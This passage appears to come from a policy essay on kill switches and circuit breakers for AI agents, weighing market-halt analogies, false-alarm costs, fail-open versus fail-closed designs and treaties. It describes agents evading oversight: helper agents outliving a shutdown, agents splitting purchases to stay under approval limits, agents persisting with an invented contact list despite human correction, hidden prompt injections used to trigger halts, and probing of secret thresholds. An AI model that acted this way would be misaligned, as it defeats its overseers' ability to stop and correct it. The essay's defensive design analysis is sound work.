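Other proposals are closer to kill switches. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests cutting agents off from payment networks such as Visa, because an agent without access to money can't do much on a large scale. The EU's AI Act already requires a stop button or something similar for high-risk systems, and a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in the US Congress in July 2026.

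Few of these ideas are ready to use. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could restart. Similarly, *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of research on AI trading agents, finds that papers often mention position limits and kill switches but rarely describe them in enough detail to reproduce.

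### What a market halt relies on

A stock exchange can measure prices, and every order on it passes through its computers, so it can stop buyers and sellers together. Waiting a few minutes is usually safe. The exchange can cancel some bad trades afterwards, and traders can use the pause to change their orders. Even markets don't always meet these conditions, as the missing prices of August 2015 and the scattered crypto exchanges of October 2025 showed. AI systems meet them less often:

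| | Coding agents | Network defence | Shopping and negotiating agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there something to measure? | Deletions, spending, outside connections | Alerts, disconnected computers | Orders, prices, customers changing seller |
| Can one party stop everyone? | Usually, if one company runs them all | No, the attacker carries on | On one marketplace, but not across several |
| Is it safe to stop? | Usually, unless a job is half finished | Often not | Usually, though offers expire |
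| Can anyone undo the damage? | Changes to code, but not leaked passwords | Disconnections, but not data theft | Often, until the goods are delivered |
| Can people use the pause? | Yes, if there aren't too many halts to check | Only if staff can act within minutes | Marketplace staff can, but most customers won't be watching |

Coding agents come closest to the market model, but even their owner has to find all of them to stop them. An agent can start helper agents, which may keep running after somebody stops the first one. Reid and colleagues recommend that a supervising agent pass any shutdown on to its helpers, and that every agent have a time limit so that a forgotten helper eventually stops by itself.

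People can use a kill switch only if they know which system to stop. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. An automatic limit on the agents' outside connections would not have required anyone to know whose agents they were.

A switch can also stop far more than its user intended. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. American users, whom the order did not cover, lost access for more than two weeks.

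Perez also analysed 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm and found that in about 80% nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, while cases of economic harm and misinformation mostly lacked the legal authority. The 80% is probably too high for AI systems in general, because a system that somebody stops early may never cause a recorded incident.

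No single marketplace can stop shopping agents that use several. Reid and colleagues add that an operator that halted everyone might have no legal protection against the companies it interrupted. Payment networks are more central, and Bank Underground argues that enforcement can be imperfect as long as it makes bad behaviour difficult enough. That standard is reasonable for fraud but less reassuring in a cascade, because any agents that can still pay will keep pushing prices in the same direction.

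Purchases are easier to undo if they don't become final immediately. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only when the negotiation began, several days earlier, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A cooling-off period would let the company cancel, but the seller would have to hold the servers for a buyer who might not want them. Having software check the limit at the moment of purchase would be cheaper for everyone.

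The last condition is that people can use the pause. A market pause gives new buyers time to arrive, but a paused agent waits and then resumes with the same instructions and memory. In mid-2025, four agents in a long-running experiment called AI Village were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A pause would not have helped unless somebody had also removed the file and corrected the agents' memories.

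Halting agents until somebody has diagnosed the problem, as *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends, therefore suits them better than a fixed timer. But nobody can say in advance how long such a halt will last, and the people diagnosing problems may have too many to handle. Breeden thinks it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does, and reviewing every halt could become just as unrealistic. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload and pausing the least important agents when the queue grows too long. They also suggest adding known errors to the queue to test whether reviewers still notice them.

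### Choosing what to measure

A falling share price is a crude sign of trouble, but everyone can see it. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests triggers that mostly measure how busy agents are, and busy agents may be doing no harm. Transactions would surge on a big shopping day, for example, and agents would create tools faster whenever a company gave them a better model. An agent can also do harm without being busy. The agent in Gray Swan's test that deleted another team's file would not have exceeded a limit on deletions per minute.

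Thresholds can adjust to what is normal at the time. Wang and Saxena recommend this for trading agents, with wider limits and smaller positions when prices are volatile. An attacker can exploit this by raising activity slowly so that the threshold rises too. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the price band followed the price down in a similar way.

Rivals would find it even harder to agree on a shared measure. The military proposal would combine the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use into one measure of escalation. Somebody would have to decide how many extra soldiers count as much as a new front. Each country would want its own strengths, such as a large army or advanced weapons, to count for little. Each would also have good reasons to hide its figures during a war.

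Designers can forbid many dangerous actions in advance, so nobody has to decide what level of activity looks suspicious. Ordinary code can let a coding agent delete only files it created, or stop a shopping agent from spending more than $200 without its owner's approval.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a theoretical case for limits that apply before a system acts. A monitor that reacts to an irreversible event is too late, however fast it is. Trading firms therefore check the size of an order before sending it. In the paper's simulation, changing the number of monitors, their powers or their thresholds did not change the probability of catastrophe. This result illustrates the argument but is not independent evidence for it, because the simulation picks the time of the catastrophe at random, regardless of what the monitors do.

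The argument is convincing for a single disastrous act, such as publishing a password. It is weaker for harm that builds up, because a monitor that reacts to the third step of a cascade can still prevent the fourth. Hard limits also cover only what their designer thought of, so an agent that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite it with a blank one. A company with many agents therefore has reason to use both hard limits on single actions and a circuit breaker for patterns that develop over time.

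### False halts and prevented losses

How much a circuit breaker stops at once can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose a company runs 200 coding agents day and night, each doing work worth $50 an hour. When an alarm stops an agent, an engineer needs half an hour to check it, so the halt costs $25 in lost work and, say, another $25 of the engineer's time. If each agent has one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the company has 144 false alarms a month, which cost $7,200.

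Suppose also that twice a month an agent actually starts something harmful, which would cost $20,000 each time if nobody stopped it. If the alarm prevents 80% of the damage, it saves $32,000 a month and is clearly worthwhile.

If each alarm instead stops all 200 agents, a false alarm costs about $5,000, and 144 of them cost $720,000. When the harm would have stayed with one agent, the company gets the same $32,000 benefit for a hundred times the cost.

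Stopping everything makes sense only when a problem seems to be spreading. The company could do so when three different agents set off alarms within ten minutes. False alarms arrive about once every five hours, so the average number in ten minutes is m = 1/30. If they are independent, the probability that at least two more follow a given alarm within ten minutes is approximately

m²/2 = 1/1,800

With 144 false alarms a month, this happens about once a year and costs about $5,000. The rule pays for itself if it prevents one moderately serious outbreak every few years.

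However, false alarms are often correlated. A new model might make all 200 agents behave unfamiliarly on the same morning. Staged release helps here too. If the company gives the new model to two agents first, their alarms alone cannot stop the other 198.

Suppose instead that outsiders suffer most of the damage, with $15,000 of each $20,000 loss falling on customers or other companies. The alarm then saves the company only $8,000 a month, slightly more than the $7,200 it spends on false alarms. If false alarms became twice as common, the company would save money by switching the alarm off, even though the alarm would prevent far more damage than it caused. A company that doesn't pay for harm to bystanders will tend to choose an alarm that is too insensitive.

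### Halts triggered on purpose

Automatic halts can be misused, because anyone who can push the measured quantity over the threshold can stop the system. The emergency stop on an escalator has the same weakness. Anyone can press it, which is very useful in an emergency, but as Perez points out, someone who presses it without good reason can injure the riders.

In the example above, an attacker could hide an instruction to delete files in a document that three of the agents will read. When all three begin to obey, the alarms work as intended and all 200 agents stop. The attack costs almost nothing, and the company loses $5,000. If the attacker can do this every day, the company loses $150,000 a month, and its engineers may be ignoring the alarm by the time a real attack comes.

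Hidden instructions are common wherever agents read what strangers write. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 hidden instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The study counted attempts to manipulate agents in general, so it does not show that anybody was trying to cause a halt, but the same method would work for that.

The company can make the attack less rewarding by looking for what the alarms have in common. If all three agents had just read the same document, software can block the document, keep those three agents stopped and let the rest continue. It can also put agents that have read material from strangers into a slower mode, where they can draft changes but need approval to make them.

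On a marketplace, the culprit may be a customer or a seller. A seller who is losing a price war could have its agents place and cancel thousands of orders until the marketplace pauses everyone. Freezing only the accounts responsible would remove the incentive, unless the seller has hundreds of accounts. This is realistic because agents are easy to create, which also makes a limit per agent ineffective. Security researchers traced Moltbook's 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each.

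Marketplaces could instead set limits for each verified owner. Reid and colleagues note that existing identity checks, which rely on official documents, phone numbers or credit cards, are hard to extend to very large numbers of users. Although meant to prevent false halts, the checks would also shut out honest people who don't have the right documents.

### When only the defence stops

An attacker would gain most from a halt that switches off the defence. If a faulty update makes a network defence disconnect hundreds of computers, a circuit breaker that turns the defence off protects the staff who need those computers, but it also helps any intruder already inside the network.

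Before installing such a breaker, a company has to decide whether the system will fail open (let everything through) or fail closed (block everything) when the breaker trips. Either can hurt bystanders. If a hospital's email filter fails open, staff receive more dangerous messages, and if it fails closed, they don't receive patients' referral letters.

A simpler and slower defence is usually better than either. The network software could keep its existing blocks in place, continue recording network activity, and disconnect more computers only when it has one of its most reliable kinds of alert or a person's approval. The hospital's filter could deliver messages from known senders and hold the rest for an hour. Such a fallback has to be set up before the emergency. Breeden has asked whether important financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, or whether one institution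 should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption.

Failing closed is more acceptable for an overseer of coding agents. If the overseer stops working, the company can limit the agents to reading and drafting until the overseer is repaired. The company mainly loses time, and no rival gains an advantage. An agent that is halfway through moving customer records may still have to finish or reverse the current step before it stops. The EU's AI Act requires a halt in a "safe state", but Perez notes that the Act doesn't settle what counts as one. Law and engineering have dealt with this problem before. For example, the operators of a chemical plant can't safely turn everything off at once and have to follow a set sequence.

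War is the hardest case. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposal argues that a breaker is worth having even if it might cause short-term defeats for the defending side, because it could keep a skirmish from becoming a wider war. That is a serious argument, but it depends on the attacker's systems stopping too. No one can halt every side on a battlefield the way a stock exchange can halt all its traders, so the proposal relies on a treaty.

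The international ban on chemical weapons has been cited as a precedent for a treaty on circuit breakers. But software is much harder to inspect than a chemical stockpile, because a country could show inspectors a working breaker and disable it minutes after they left. Even if both sides complied, a pause could favour an invader that had already taken the territory it wanted. Without a treaty, a country can still reduce the danger by requiring a person to approve any automated strike in response to an attack. This removes one automatic step from a cycle of retaliation, whatever the other side does.

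### Behaviour near the threshold

Traders sometimes rush to sell before a long market closure, and AI agents could behave similarly. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a fixed daily allowance for an online service. Each agent uses as much as its task requires, the allowance runs out early, and every agent has to stop, including those that used little. A circuit breaker that paused all the agents when 90% of the allowance was gone could make this worse, because an agent that expected the pause would have a reason to use the service sooner.

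Some evidence suggests that agents manage shared resources badly. In the GovSim simulations, language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. With neutral instructions, they usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have made it last. The simulations did not test a circuit breaker, so whether agents would rush towards one is still a guess.

Other agents might stay just below the threshold that triggers a circuit breaker. A shopping agent that needs approval for purchases over $200 could split a $600 order into four orders of $150. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposal raises the same concern about armies, which might achieve their aims without triggering the breaker.

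Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the triggers secret so that agents can't plan around them. Secrecy gives limited protection against someone who can experiment. If a threshold lies somewhere between 1 and 1,000 orders an hour, an attacker who halves the range with each test will find it in about ten tests. Some of those tests will trigger a halt, so secrecy works better if the attacker loses a hard-to-replace account with each halt. Secret limits are also unfair to honest users. A small shop whose purchasing agent keeps freezing can't correct the problem if nobody will say what caused it.

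Designers can often set the limit so that agents gain nothing by rushing. Each agent in the team could have its own share of the daily allowance, so that none could use up another's. A spending limit could apply to the day's total instead of each purchase, so that splitting an order wouldn't get around it. The limit should also be low enough that an agent running just below it does only tolerable damage before somebody notices. If an agent can delete five files an hour and an engineer checks its work every eight hours, it can delete at most 40 files between checks.

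Slowing agents down needs more care. Suppose one energy supplier cuts its price slightly and thousands of customers' agents switch to it at once. The supplier then raises its price, so the agents all move to the next one, which does the same. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. This would give people time to intervene, but it could also make the swings larger, because customers would switch to each supplier based on an old price. At a minimum, the agent should check the price again before the switch goes through.

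A limit on the number of switches is safer, because it makes the reaction weaker as well as slower. If 10,000 customers want to join a supplier that may accept only 500 a day, the supplier can see the demand coming and adjust its price gradually. But customers have to wait, and the last of them would spend 20 days on a more expensive tariff.
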